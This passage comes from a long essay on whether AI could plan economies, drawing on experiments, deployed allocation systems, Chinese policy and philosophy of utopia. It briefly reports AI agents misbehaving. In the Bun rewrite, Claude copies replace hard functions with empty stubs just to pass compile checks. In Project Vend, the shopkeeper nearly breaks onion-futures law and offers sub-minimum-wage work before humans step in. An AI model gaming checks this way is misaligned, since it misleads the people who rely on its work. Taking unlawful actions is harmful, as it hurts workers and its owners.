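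Each rule has a weakness. With equal shares, a player who puts in one more coin gets back only 0.4, so people put in less and less as the game goes on. Paying players in proportion to the coins they put in removes this problem but keeps the rich player rich. Under the third rule, the rich player puts in 5 coins and gets 2.5 back. Poor players quickly learned to contribute, but rich players didn't put in any more over time, which left less for everybody.

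The AI needed a lot of practice to find a better rule, and practising on people would have been slow and expensive. Koster and colleagues therefore used records of about 4,000 earlier players to train programs that played and voted as people do, and the AI practised on these programs. New players then tried the AI's rule and a rival rule for ten rounds each, and voted on which to use in the last rounds.

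| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins put in | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction put in | 54.5% |
| A rule from an AI that practised on purely rational players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The AI's rule resembled the third standard rule, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. The AI trained on rational players found a cruder rule when starting incomes were unequal. It gave most of the payout to the three poor players, who could outvote the rich one, but when real people played, the rich players soon stopped contributing and everybody ended up with less. When all the players started with the same amount, the two AIs' rules were about equally popular. A planner may therefore need to know how real people behave, not just how rational players would, particularly when people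 start with unequal amounts.

The AI also competed against human referees, 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. Compared with the AI, they were reluctant to give the rich player a low payout, and they gave poor players too little for contributing most of what they had. The AI had practised far more, but the referees had a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair treatment. Unlike the AI, they could also remember what each player had done in earlier rounds.

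The AI's rule did less well against the strongest alternative, which paid players according to the fraction of their starting amount they put in. When starting amounts were most unequal, the AI's rule got 47.4% of the votes against it, which is statistically a tie. A narrow win also leaves many people with a rule they didn't want. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that training an AI to win votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and say they don't support "AI government". They want AI to propose policies and elected people to decide whether to adopt them.

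### Keeping a shared pool from running dry

In that game the players got new coins every round, however badly they had behaved. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) studies a harder problem, in which the resource can run out. Four players share one pool. Each round, the planner decides how much of it to give each player. The players keep some and return the rest, which then grows. If they keep too much, the pool runs out and the game ends for everyone. This is closer to managing a fishery or a forest than the earlier game was.

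The AI planner's objective was to maximise the total that players kept over the whole game. It again practised on programs that imitated people. Then 640 people played for up to 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of four rules. When the planner gave everybody equal shares, most pools collapsed, and only 5% of games reached the last round with all four players still taking part. When it gave shares in proportion to what people had last returned, 60% of games lasted, but never with all four players. Anybody who returned nothing then received nothing, so they had nothing to return and could never rejoin. An even mixture of the two rules kept all four players in to the end in 30% of games.

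Under the AI planner, the players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, the best of the alternatives, and they shared it more equally. The AI was more generous when the pool was full. It cut off players who kept too much, but usually let them back in soon after. In 65% of its games somebody was still playing at the end, and in more than half of those games all four players were.

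Nobody had told the AI to reduce inequality. Keeping everybody in the game seems to have been a good way to raise the total, since a player who gets nothing can't return anything. The planner that sent more fresh food to Hill also raised the total, but by giving River less. A planner that maximises a total may treat people fairly in one economy and badly in another, depending on whether it needs their cooperation. If machines take over most of the work, the planner would lose less by cutting people off.

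Koster and colleagues then studied the AI's decisions and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. It worked about as well, and players preferred it. This approach suits an AI adviser, which would find a good policy and leave people to adopt a version they can check. The taxes that nobody could explain suggest that this may not always be possible.

The pool experiment is better evidence about a well-organised society than about an optimal one, because keeping the pool full and everybody fed from it is a threshold. The AI met that threshold more often than the simple rules did, but about a third of its pools still ran dry. A city also has thousands of overlapping pools, such as car parks, clinics and water supplies, and its people deal mostly with their neighbours. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies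 this case using a game in which each person is also a local pool and the planner can influence people only through what it allocates. The paper says it is still an open question whether such a planner can keep people cooperating when some have many more connections than others.

### AI agents that order dinner

In all of these games, people or programs chose from a short list of moves, but language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also ask questions and haggle. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which language models act for both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers each want a specific meal, such as flautas at a place with live music, and 300 restaurants compete to serve them. A customer's agent searches, messages some of the restaurants, receives offers and pays for one. If the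 meal has everything the customer asked for, the agent scores the meal's value minus its price. Otherwise, it loses the price.

When the agents started with the three restaurants that fitted best but still had to ask about prices and extras such as parking, some models came very close to the highest possible total score. The agents did worse when they had to search for restaurants themselves, but the leading models still did better than a rule of always picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. This supports the idea that AI agents could coordinate trade without a planner, at least where finding the right business is easy.

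When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the total score fell by 4.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 with little time to reason, and by 65.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they saw. They also tended to accept the first offer that arrived, which Bansal and colleagues report gave fast replies an advantage of 10 to 30 times over better quality. In a real market, this would lead restaurants to compete on how quickly they reply instead of how well they cook.

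These models came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have lost the habit. A superintelligence is unlikely to be confused by a hundred menus. The experiment's scoring is a more lasting problem, because it counts only the customers' gains. If a restaurant cuts its price by $5, the score rises by $5, although the restaurant loses the same amount. The simulation also sets the value of a meal at twice its usual price, so a customer who wants a $30 dinner counts three times as much as one who wants a $10 dinner, even if the second is hungrier.

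### What the scores leave out

In each of these experiments, people chose the score, even if they only decided that votes would be the score. With a score and enough practice, the learning planners matched or beat the standard rules in most comparisons. A superintelligence should do at least as well in such games. But the planners could practise enough only because the designers had a copy of the economy for them to practise on. The DeepMind teams could build accurate copies of their players because thousands of people had already played similar short games with simple choices. Nobody has a comparable record of how a whole country would react to policies it has never tried. A superintelligence might need much less practice, but these experiments don't show how much less.

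Nobody in these experiments could invent anything either. Wood and stone always make the same kind of house, and the restaurants never change their menus. Fernández Salguero's score includes a loss for missed innovation, but the program calculates the planner's loss from settings for outside disruption, and no firm or planner ever discovers a new product. A planner could win every one of these contests without inventing anything, so they don't test Hayek's claim that some knowledge doesn't exist until people try things.

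The experiments also leave out politics. The simulated taxpayers can't lobby their planner, and the players in the pool game can't replace theirs. Zheng and colleagues warn that somebody could manipulate a future, larger version of their system to increase inequality, and then hide behind the AI's authority. Nothing in the experiment would catch this, because the planner pursues whatever objective its owner gives it.

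People would also disagree about the score. Trying many sets of weights, as Fernández Salguero did, shows whether a result survives some of that disagreement. But in any weighted sum, enough extra output can make up for violating somebody's rights, and many people reject that kind of trade. Fernández Salguero suggests first ruling out every outcome that violates basic rights, then comparing only the rest. Koster and colleagues similarly suggest that protections for minorities could be built into the objective of their vote-winning AI. Somebody would have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly. A majority vote is a poor way to decide that, since the protections are meant to limit what the majority can do.

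## Systems in use: what happens when software allocates goods and directs work

Software already decides which power stations run, who gets some donated kidneys and which driver collects a passenger. The people affected can bargain, cheat, sue and vote, unlike the players in most simulations. Many of these systems are ordinary optimisation programs that few people would call intelligent. Systems of this kind work best where people largely agree on what the software should achieve.

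### Electricity every five minutes

In much of the United States, the owners of power stations tell a grid operator how much electricity they would supply and at what price. About every five minutes, the operator's computer works out the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any power line. To do this, it solves a much bigger version of the linear programme for bread and cloth.

Suppose a wind farm in the north offers 60 megawatts for nothing. In the south, a gas plant offers 75 megawatts at $40 per megawatt-hour, and an oil plant offers 50 at $90. The north needs 10 megawatts and the south needs 120.

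| Line between north and south | Wind | Gas | Oil | Cost per hour | Price in north | Price in south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries as much as needed | 60 | 70 | 0 | $2,800 | $40 | $40 |
| Carries only 40 megawatts | 50 | 75 | 5 | $3,450 | $0 | $90 |

The price in each place is a shadow price, the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. With the weaker line, the wind farm has power to spare, so an extra megawatt-hour costs nothing in the north, but in the south it has to come from the oil plant. The prices also show that one more megawatt of line capacity would save $90 an hour.

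Before these systems arrived, each utility mostly ran its own plants and arranged trades with its neighbours. Steve Cicala (2022), in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, found that as areas switched between 1999 and 2012, the extra cost of running expensive plants while cheaper ones stood idle fell by 16%, and the gains from trade between areas rose by 55%. Economists usually count this as a success for markets, but it is also a success for central computation, because one program replaced the decisions of many control rooms.

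Both sides of the planning debate can therefore cite the grid as evidence, but it is an unusually easy case. A megawatt-hour is the same product whoever makes it, meters measure it exactly, and hardly anybody objects to using the cheaper of two similar plants. The program counts smoke as a cost only if a tax or permit makes the owner pay for it. The gas plant's owner also knows what gas costs because gas is traded outside the grid, much as Walmart knows what its suppliers charge for beans.

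The program also depends on honest bids. In 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million to settle allegations that it had designed bids to extract excessive payments from grid operators in California and the Midwest. A more intelligent program might have detected the pattern sooner.

Good dispatch also cannot supply electricity that nobody can generate. When a winter storm froze gas wells and power stations in Texas in February 2021, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, even though the wholesale price was at its legal maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour. A superintelligence that controlled only dispatch would have faced the same shortage. If somebody had been willing to pay for it, one that also controlled investment could have insulated the wells years earlier.

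### Kidneys without prices

A woman with failing kidneys may have a husband who wants to give her one of his, but his blood or tissue type doesn't match hers. If another couple has the same problem, and each husband matches the other's wife, the couples can swap. Kidney exchanges use software to look for these swaps. Paying for a kidney is illegal almost everywhere, so the software has to match donors with patients without using prices.

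Kidney exchange software lists the possible swaps between two or three patient-donor pairs, scores each one, and picks the set with the highest total score in which no pair appears twice. It also looks for chains that start with someone who donates to a stranger. Surgeons usually do all the operations in a swap at the same time, because a husband could back out once his wife had her new kidney. Exchanges keep swaps short so that this is possible.

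Half a swap is useless, so the calculation is like the choice between the crane and the boats, and no known method is fast in every case. But it is manageable in practice. In 2007 David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm found the best matches in simulated pools of 10,000 pairs.

Choosing what to maximise is harder than it looks, because planned transplants can fall through. Suppose the program can arrange either a two-way or a three-way swap, and the whole swap is cancelled if any one transplant fails its final medical tests. If each transplant has an 80% chance of passing, the two-way swap produces 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 transplants on average, and the three-way swap produces 3 × 0.8³ = 1.54. At 60%, the figures are 0.72 and 0.65, so the two-way swap is better. A program that counted planned transplants would choose the three-way swap both times. In the early years of one national exchange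 in the US, fewer than one in ten matches led to a transplant, according to work by John Dickerson, Ariel Procaccia and Sandholm.

Medical committees set the priorities, and may give extra points to children or to patients whose immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys. Deciding how many easy transplants to give up for one of those patients is a moral question, and the software only applies the answer. Rachel Freedman and colleagues, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked members of the public to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and health. They used the answers only to break ties between plans with equally many transplants. That seems wise, since many people would object to being passed over for a kidney because of a public survey about drinking.

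American kidney exchanges now arrange about a thousand transplants a year, many of them for people who would otherwise have waited years on dialysis. But Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues estimated in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019) that fixing the system's failures could increase the number of transplants by 30% to 63%. Hospitals tend to match their easiest pairs with each other and send the difficult ones to the national exchanges, whose algorithms can only match the pairs that hospitals submit. Agarwal and colleagues think the remedy is to require hospitals to take part or reward them better for the pairs they submit. A superintelligence could probably design a very good reward scheme, but hospitals, insurers and the government would have to adopt it.

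### Drivers and couriers

Everybody who orders a taxi wants it to come quickly, but people agree much less about what the driver should earn or how long other passengers should wait. The company that writes the software also has its own interests.

Suppose Ana orders a car just before Ben does. One driver is two minutes from Ana and three from Ben, and another is four minutes from Ana and ten from Ben. If the app sends Ana the nearest car, she waits two minutes and Ben waits ten. If it considers both requests together, it can send the first car to Ben and the second to Ana, so Ben waits three minutes and Ana four. This saves five minutes in total, although Ana waits two minutes longer. Matching riders this way across a city means cars spend less time empty. *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business* (Cramer and Krueger, 2016) found that Uber drivers in Los Angeles had a passenger for 64% of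 the miles they drove, compared with 41% for taxi drivers. Taxis also faced older regulations, so software doesn't explain the whole difference.

Prices do some of the work too. When too few cars are free, an app may send drivers on long journeys to reach their passengers, which leaves even fewer cars free. Uber raises fares in busy places to prevent this. The system that raised them broke down in New York for 26 minutes early on New Year's Day 2015. According to a study by Jonathan Hall, Cory Kendrick and Chris Nosko, waiting times rose sharply and only about a quarter of requests led to a ride. (Uber employed some of the researchers, but the failure itself was an accident, which makes it a useful experiment.)

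Juan Camilo Castillo's *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* estimates that, compared with fixed fares, these changing fares gave passengers a gain equivalent to 3.6% of Uber's gross revenue, while drivers lost 1% and the company lost 0.5%. Passengers at every income level gained, and drivers who worked long hours lost the most. The total benefit went up, as it does when the planner sends more fresh food to Hill, but a rule that put drivers first would favour fixed fares.

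Later changes may have been worse for drivers. Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford studied 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers who shared their Uber records. After the company began to set pay and fares separately for each trip in 2023, its typical share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and most of these drivers earned less per hour. Uber disputes the findings, and drivers who volunteer their data may be unusually dissatisfied. Still, a company that can predict the lowest pay a driver will accept has a reason to offer it.

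The ratchet effect has put couriers in danger. The Chinese magazine Renwu reported in 2020 that the maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Couriers ran red lights to keep up, and their faster times then fed into the estimates for later orders. After a public outcry, the delivery company Meituan promised couriers eight extra minutes of flexibility.

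A more capable system would have information about the red lights, but whether it slowed deliveries down would depend on how much weight its owner gave to injuries compared with late dinners. These cases are good evidence that software can coordinate strangers, and also evidence that someone other than the worker usually chooses the objective.

### Finding the poor in Togo

When the pandemic struck in 2020, the government of Togo wanted to send cash to poor people but had no register of them. It first paid informal workers in the cities, whom it identified by the occupations on voter records. For rural areas, it worked with the charity GiveDirectly and researchers to find the poorest people in the hundred poorest districts.

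Emily Aiken and colleagues describe the method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They used satellite images to help find the poor districts. They then surveyed several thousand people by telephone to estimate each household's consumption, and trained a program to predict those estimates from phone records, such as calls, data use and mobile payments. The program estimated the consumption of millions of other subscribers, and those with the lowest estimates could receive money.

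An exclusion error means failing to pay somebody who is poor enough to qualify. The phone method made 4–21% fewer of these errors than the geographic methods the government was considering. So if one of those methods had missed 50 of the 100 poorest people in an area, the phone method would have missed between 40 and 48. The phone method would have made 9–35% more errors than methods based on a full register of households, but such a register would have taken a long time to build, and people needed the money immediately.

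The program therefore did better than the practical alternatives but still missed many poor people. Some had no phone, so even a superintelligence would probably have to ask village leaders about them or send someone to check.

The objective was also debatable. Low consumption is a proxy for need, and the government could instead have favoured people who had lost their jobs or had the most children. If payments continued for years, people would learn to look poor. In a Kenyan experiment by Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight, participants changed how they used their phones when a program rewarded particular patterns. Rules designed to anticipate such changes worked better than ordinary ones, but designing them requires knowing how hard each pattern is to fake.

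### Debts that did not exist

Togo's program could wrongly leave people out, while a much simpler one in Australia demanded money from people who owed nothing. From 2015, a government scheme later nicknamed Robodebt looked for people who had earned too much to qualify for their welfare payments. The payments depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often covered the whole year, so the program divided the annual figure by 26.

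Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. She earned $26,000 over the year, so the program treats her as if she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight. If that income is too high for the benefit, she appears to owe all 13 payments, or $6,500, although she reported everything correctly. She then has to find old payslips to prove that her reports were correct.

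The system treated an average as proof of what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight, and it made people disprove the debt. Those rules were at fault, since the arithmetic was simple and correct. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that using averages this way would be unlawful unless the law changed. Automation made the harm much greater, because officials who had once examined about 20,000 cases a year could now send that many notices in a week.

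People could appeal, and some won. From 2017 a tribunal member repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. But these rulings weren't published, the department neither challenged them nor changed the scheme, and other people kept receiving notices. By the end of 2019, when the government stopped using averaging, it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called Robodebt crude, cruel, unfair and illegal.

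The lawyers had spotted the error, as a superintelligent adviser would have done immediately, but the ministers wanted budget savings and their officials had little reason to bring them bad news. Society corrects a mistake like this only if one person's successful appeal can stop the whole scheme. An AI in charge of benefits would need the same check even if it made far fewer mistakes, because each mistake could affect everybody in the country within a day.

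### AI shopkeepers

Each of these programs does one task that people defined in advance. An AI agent can choose among many kinds of action, which makes it closer to a planner or a manager. *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic, working with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the AI into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

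Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that its AI shopkeeper did better in the project's second phase. The AI ran on newer models, could see what it had paid for its stock, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures and checklists.

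Adding a boss was less successful. A second AI, called Seymour Cash, set sales targets, and discounts needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that the boss and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. This is a small piece of evidence that a million copies of one planner could all overlook the same thing.

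The AI also nearly signed a contract that would have broken an American law against onion futures, and offered someone work as a security guard for less than the minimum wage, but human staff stopped both.

Andon Labs has since opened a real shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, though Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. At a café run in a similar way, the AI advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made the job offers. But *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (The Star, 2026) reports that the shop had empty front windows, no price tags and far too many candles. One of the founders claims in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) that the shop is making a profit. That is hard to believe, since its reported sales at about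 that time were only $2,000, barely enough to pay two full-time workers for a week.

These shops show that current agents can do most of a shopkeeper's separate tasks and still choose the wrong things to sell. A superintelligence wouldn't make stocking mistakes like buying too many candles. The experiments are more informative about the setting, because the shops always had outside prices, human staff and owners who could step in. They can't show how an AI would behave if it ran every shop and nobody could overrule it.

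### One project with tests and two without

A much larger project went far better. Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that made certain memory errors easy to commit. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Claude to translate all of it into Rust, which prevents many of those errors. The work took 11 days in May 2026. One engineer supervised about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and the computing would have cost about $165,000 at normal prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year.

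One copy wrote a piece of code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another made the corrections. Early on, copies undid each other's unsaved changes in shared files, so Sumner changed the instructions. Later, when he asked for code that would compile (pass the basic checks needed to run at all), some copies replaced difficult functions with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. He had to tell the reviewing copies to reject such substitutions.

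The project could recover from these mistakes because Bun already had tests that didn't depend on the programming language, with more than a million checks. The new version had to pass them all, but it still introduced 19 known faults that the tests had missed, which the team later fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in presenting the project favourably, but the software developer Willison (2026) confirmed that the Rust version is inside Claude Code, which Anthropic ships to users.

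*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished research papers, allowing six days and $3,000 of AI use for each. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all the technical problems themselves. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded one result 2 and the other 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

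The agents had mostly failed at choosing what to do. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. They dropped promising ideas after weak tests, and both left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

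The comparison is not controlled, because Sumner used a newer model and watched it closely, while Kirgis and colleagues mostly left theirs alone. The Kirgis study covers only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them. A second system did little better on one of the questions, but later models may well succeed. A superintelligence would by definition be a better researcher than any of the people involved.

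People could still check more easily whether an AI had organised a city well than whether it had made the city optimal. Sumner could check a million details automatically, and the researchers could recognise a bad answer because they had spent months on the same question. People could also write tests for a well-organised city, but to check a claim that a city was optimal, they would have neither tests nor experts who had already worked on the question.

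### China's proposals and China's practice

The article in The Economist that spread the phrase "AI communism" in August 2026 was mainly about ideas. According to the Russian broadcaster Vesti's account of it, some Chinese economists, including people connected with state planning, think AI could solve an old problem of planned economies by matching supply to demand as it changes. Vesti's example of the problem is the piles of tinned seaweed left in Soviet shops after planners ordered far more than anybody wanted. A neural network might have predicted the surplus, but shopkeepers could have reported it by telephone within weeks, and the Soviet planners' bigger failure was that they didn't act on such reports.

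The legal scholar Feng Xiang, quoted in the University at Buffalo reply to Acemoglu, goes further and calls AI "a real alternative to the market signals". Others care more about ownership than about calculation. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, writes in *AI Is reviving Chinese Marxist economics* (2026) that China's Marxist economists fear investors will abandon industry for property and other assets that earn rent. They hope that open-source AI, available to even the smallest manufacturer, will push automation so far that there is little left for owners to extract. Varoufakis is sympathetic, but he asks whether the result would be human flourishing or a new elite.

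The government's policy is more conventional. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, officials set targets for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to a column in the newspaper Vedomosti. Kommersant reports that China plans to put $280 billion into AI over three or four years. It also quotes Anton Sviridenko, the head of a Russian economic institute, as saying that AI has so far mostly helped to develop the market system.

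China still has five-year plans, and the latest runs until 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) says the plan signals the government's technological targets and the tools it is likely to use to reach them. Lowy Institute's *Chinese ambassador’s rosy pitch masks Xi’s top-down power play* sees it as a statement of political intent and national security strategy, not as nostalgia for Maoist central planning. Nothing public suggests that an AI decides how much steel or bread China produces. Chinese firms use AI to forecast sales and direct couriers, as firms elsewhere do, and they sell most of their goods at market prices.

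China's experience doesn't yet show whether AI planning works, but it does show that a government keen on AI still makes choices about distribution that have little to do with computing power. When growth slowed in 2026, the authorities chose wider use of technology over more public spending, according to Semafor's *Beijing looks to cutting-edge technology to revive flagging growth* (2026). Bloomberg's *Xi’s AI Nightmare Is an Out-of-Control Welfare State* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping has long resisted giving cash directly to households. Togo, with far less money and technology, gave households cash within weeks of the pandemic's arrival.

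But the government has begun to worry about jobs. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, describes guidelines of 23 October under which local governments should be prudent about how fast they introduce AI in industries with many workers. He says no body this senior has called for caution so clearly before, although the government still wants AI to spread.

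## Philosophical argument: should anyone aim at the best possible society?

Togo's officials wanted to get cash to poor people quickly, not to build the best possible welfare system, and few people would blame them. Whoever directs a superintelligence might likewise ask only for a society in which everybody has enough and mistakes get corrected. Some philosophers think that aiming no higher than this could be a terrible waste.

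### The case for aiming at the best

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a future that would delight most people. A hundred billion people are very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. The paper calls this "common-sense utopia" and argues that it could still miss most of the value that was possible.

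It might contain a moral error that nobody living there would notice. In many past societies, it wasn't obvious to people that slavery was wrong. A future society might own conscious software and treat it like any other program. If it gave the software votes instead, the software could multiply until humans had almost no say. Or the society might misunderstand wellbeing and fill itself with machines in a state of bliss, without friendship or knowledge. (If conscious experience is all that matters, the mistake would be not building those machines.)

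Moorhouse and MacAskill measure how much such a society would lose by using gambles to score whole futures, much as Harsanyi used them to measure one person's preferences. Extinction scores 0, and the best future that humanity could realistically reach scores 1. A future scores below 0.5 if an even chance of the best future or extinction would be better than having that future for certain. So anyone who scores common-sense utopia below 0.5 has to think it would be better to give it up for that gamble, with its 50% chance of extinction.

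One reason to score it so low is that a future's value may be the product of its ratings on the things that matter, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. The table compares the product of five such ratings, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, with their average when each rating is a random number between 0 and 1.

| | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the middling future | 0.009 | 0.50 |
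| Value of a future in the top 0.1% | 0.48 or more | 0.87 or more |
| Share of futures at least half as good as that | 1.5% | 69% |

If we multiply a future's scores, one bad score ruins it, so hardly any future comes close to the best, whereas most futures do fairly well if we average the scores. Multiplying seems reasonable for some things, since chronic pain can spoil a life in which everything else goes right. But a healthy, free and friendly society with bad music hasn't lost nearly everything, so multiplying seems wrong for other things. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, which are not hard to imagine. A planner that took big risks to reach the best future might cause one of those.

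The argument's most extreme conclusions are about how large a civilisation should become. Humanity's descendants might be able to reach about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. If humanity were offered ten billion years on Earth, with nearly every life better than the best life so far, on condition that nobody ever used anything outside the solar system, most governments would probably accept at once. On this view, accepting would be one of the worst decisions ever made. The view also implies that a superintelligence that faithfully obeyed decent people would be dangerous, because they would ask it for too little.

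The argument needs three assumptions about value:

- We can compare any two futures, and we should rank gambles between them consistently, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.
- Either value keeps growing roughly in proportion to the resources that people use well, or even a trace of something bad counts heavily against a future.
- The best uses of resources are far better than uses that are merely good.

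Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a ceiling on value, which might put a happy solar system close to the best possible outcome, rarely makes a near-best society easier to reach. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a great deal of other life, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is again nearly proportional to its size. If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, and we count good and bad things separately, a vast civilisation could contain enough suffering to cancel much of the good even if only a minute fraction of it went wrong.

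Moorhouse and MacAskill find one view on which a great future is easy to reach. It subtracts the bad from the good, then caps the result at a low level. Strangely, this view implies that if a million galaxies of misery exactly offset a million galaxies of happiness, adding one happy solar system would turn a future as bad as extinction into a nearly ideal one. It is also strange to prefer a coin toss that risks extinction to common-sense utopia, and many people will be more certain that this preference is wrong than they are of any premise about galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion doesn't seem intuitively obvious.

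They also ask what to do if you aren't sure which moral view is right. For example, a cautious plan might give a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with 5% each for a near-best future and extinction. A bold plan might give a 70% chance of a near-best future, 20% of extinction and 10% of a dystopia. To combine the moral views, you have to put them on a common scale. One way to do this makes the bold plan far worse than extinction, and another makes it much better than the cautious plan. Ana's 2 raised the same problem, but for people instead of moral theories.

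*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that, even if the argument is right, a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren or hollow. It might also be hard to reduce the loss, which MacAskill considers the strongest argument against his view, according to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*.

### Popper: fix what is plainly wrong

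In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper attacked what he called utopian engineering, which means drawing up a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuilding everything to match. He preferred piecemeal engineering, which means finding the worst evils and fixing them one at a time.

Popper argued that small changes are easier to learn from. A city that changes only its bread ration can soon see whether people eat better, but if it replaces its farms, shops, schools and courts in the same year and people go hungry, nobody can tell which change was to blame. He also argued that a blueprint takes decades to carry out and needs a strong central authority. Big changes always hurt somebody, so the authority gets used to ignoring complaints, including justified ones. Popper also thought that no rational method could settle which ideal was correct, so believers in an ideal would end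 up using force.

A superintelligence would weaken the argument about learning, because it could run many trials at once and might be much better at working out which causes had which effects. It wouldn't weaken the argument about power, because a planner that was almost always right would have even less reason to listen to complaints, and people would find it harder to tell when it was wrong.

Piecemeal reform can also fail by its own standards. In the valley with the fertiliser monopoly, each reform made things worse without the other. In the Forethought essay on viatopia, MacAskill adds that the arrival of superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and somebody would have to decide which to tackle first. Popper could answer that we don't need a picture of the ideal society to see that hunger is more urgent than potholes. He would be right, but his method gives much less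 guidance once a society has dealt with its obvious evils.

### Simon: stop when it is good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, argued in the 1950s that people rarely look for the best option. Instead, they decide what would be acceptable and take the first option that meets that standard. He called this satisficing and thought it sensible for anyone with limited time, information and brainpower.

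Suppose you are looking for a flat, and the quality of flats is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each viewing takes effort that you value at 2 points. If the best flat so far scores *x*, another viewing improves on it by (100 – *x*)²/200 points on average. That is worth the effort only while *x* is below 80, so you should take the first flat that scores more than 80. If a machine could view flats with a hundredth of the effort, you should keep looking until one scores more than 98.

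Economists often reply to Simon in this way, by treating satisficing as optimisation that takes the time and effort of searching into account. On this view, a superintelligence would set a higher standard. But the calculation works only because you know that flats score up to 100 and how their scores are spread. Simon argued that people usually don't know such things. Nobody knows the range of possible societies, and trying one out would burden its inhabitants far more than an afternoon of viewing flats.

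The philosopher Michael Slote later defended satisficing as a moral view, on which it can be fine to choose a good outcome over a better one. Critics find this perverse when the better outcome would make nobody worse off. If new lorry routes would improve River's diet and harm nobody, it seems wrong to refuse them because River already eats decently. A satisficer can accept every such improvement and still deny that anyone must aim at the best possible society, because accepting them requires only the Pareto standard, not a full ranking of societies.

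### Nozick: let people choose their own

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick took it as obvious that no one kind of life could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses. His utopia is a framework in which people can found whatever communities they like and leave those they dislike. A community can have any rules, however strict, provided that its members chose to live there. Communities that nobody wants to live in empty out, so people can search for good ways to live by trying them, with no planner to rank the options.

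*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) looks at how such a world might fail once AI is very advanced. The outcome depends on how well each community sustains its culture and how easily people and ideas cross its borders. If borders are open and cultures are weak, one culture could spread everywhere, perhaps through propaganda that AI tailors to each person. Communities that feared this might seal themselves off, use AI to screen every incoming message, and let nobody leave. If cultures decayed behind closed borders, people would have nothing left to choose between. The framework works only if borders are open enough for people to leave and cultures are strong enough to survive contact.

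So somebody has to look after the framework. An AI could do that, and it is a far smaller job than running an economy, but it would still involve hard choices. Children don't choose the community they grow up in, animals can't choose one, and conscious software might not be free to leave. The framework also needs rules about who gets land and what one community may do to its neighbours' air. Nozick's proposal greatly reduces how much anybody has to rank, but it still requires some ranking of what communities must not do.

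### Gaus: people will keep disagreeing about the ideal

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus asked when knowing the ideal society would help anyone improve a real one. He pictured possible societies as a landscape in which similar ones are close together and better ones are higher. A row of five societies is enough to show the problem.

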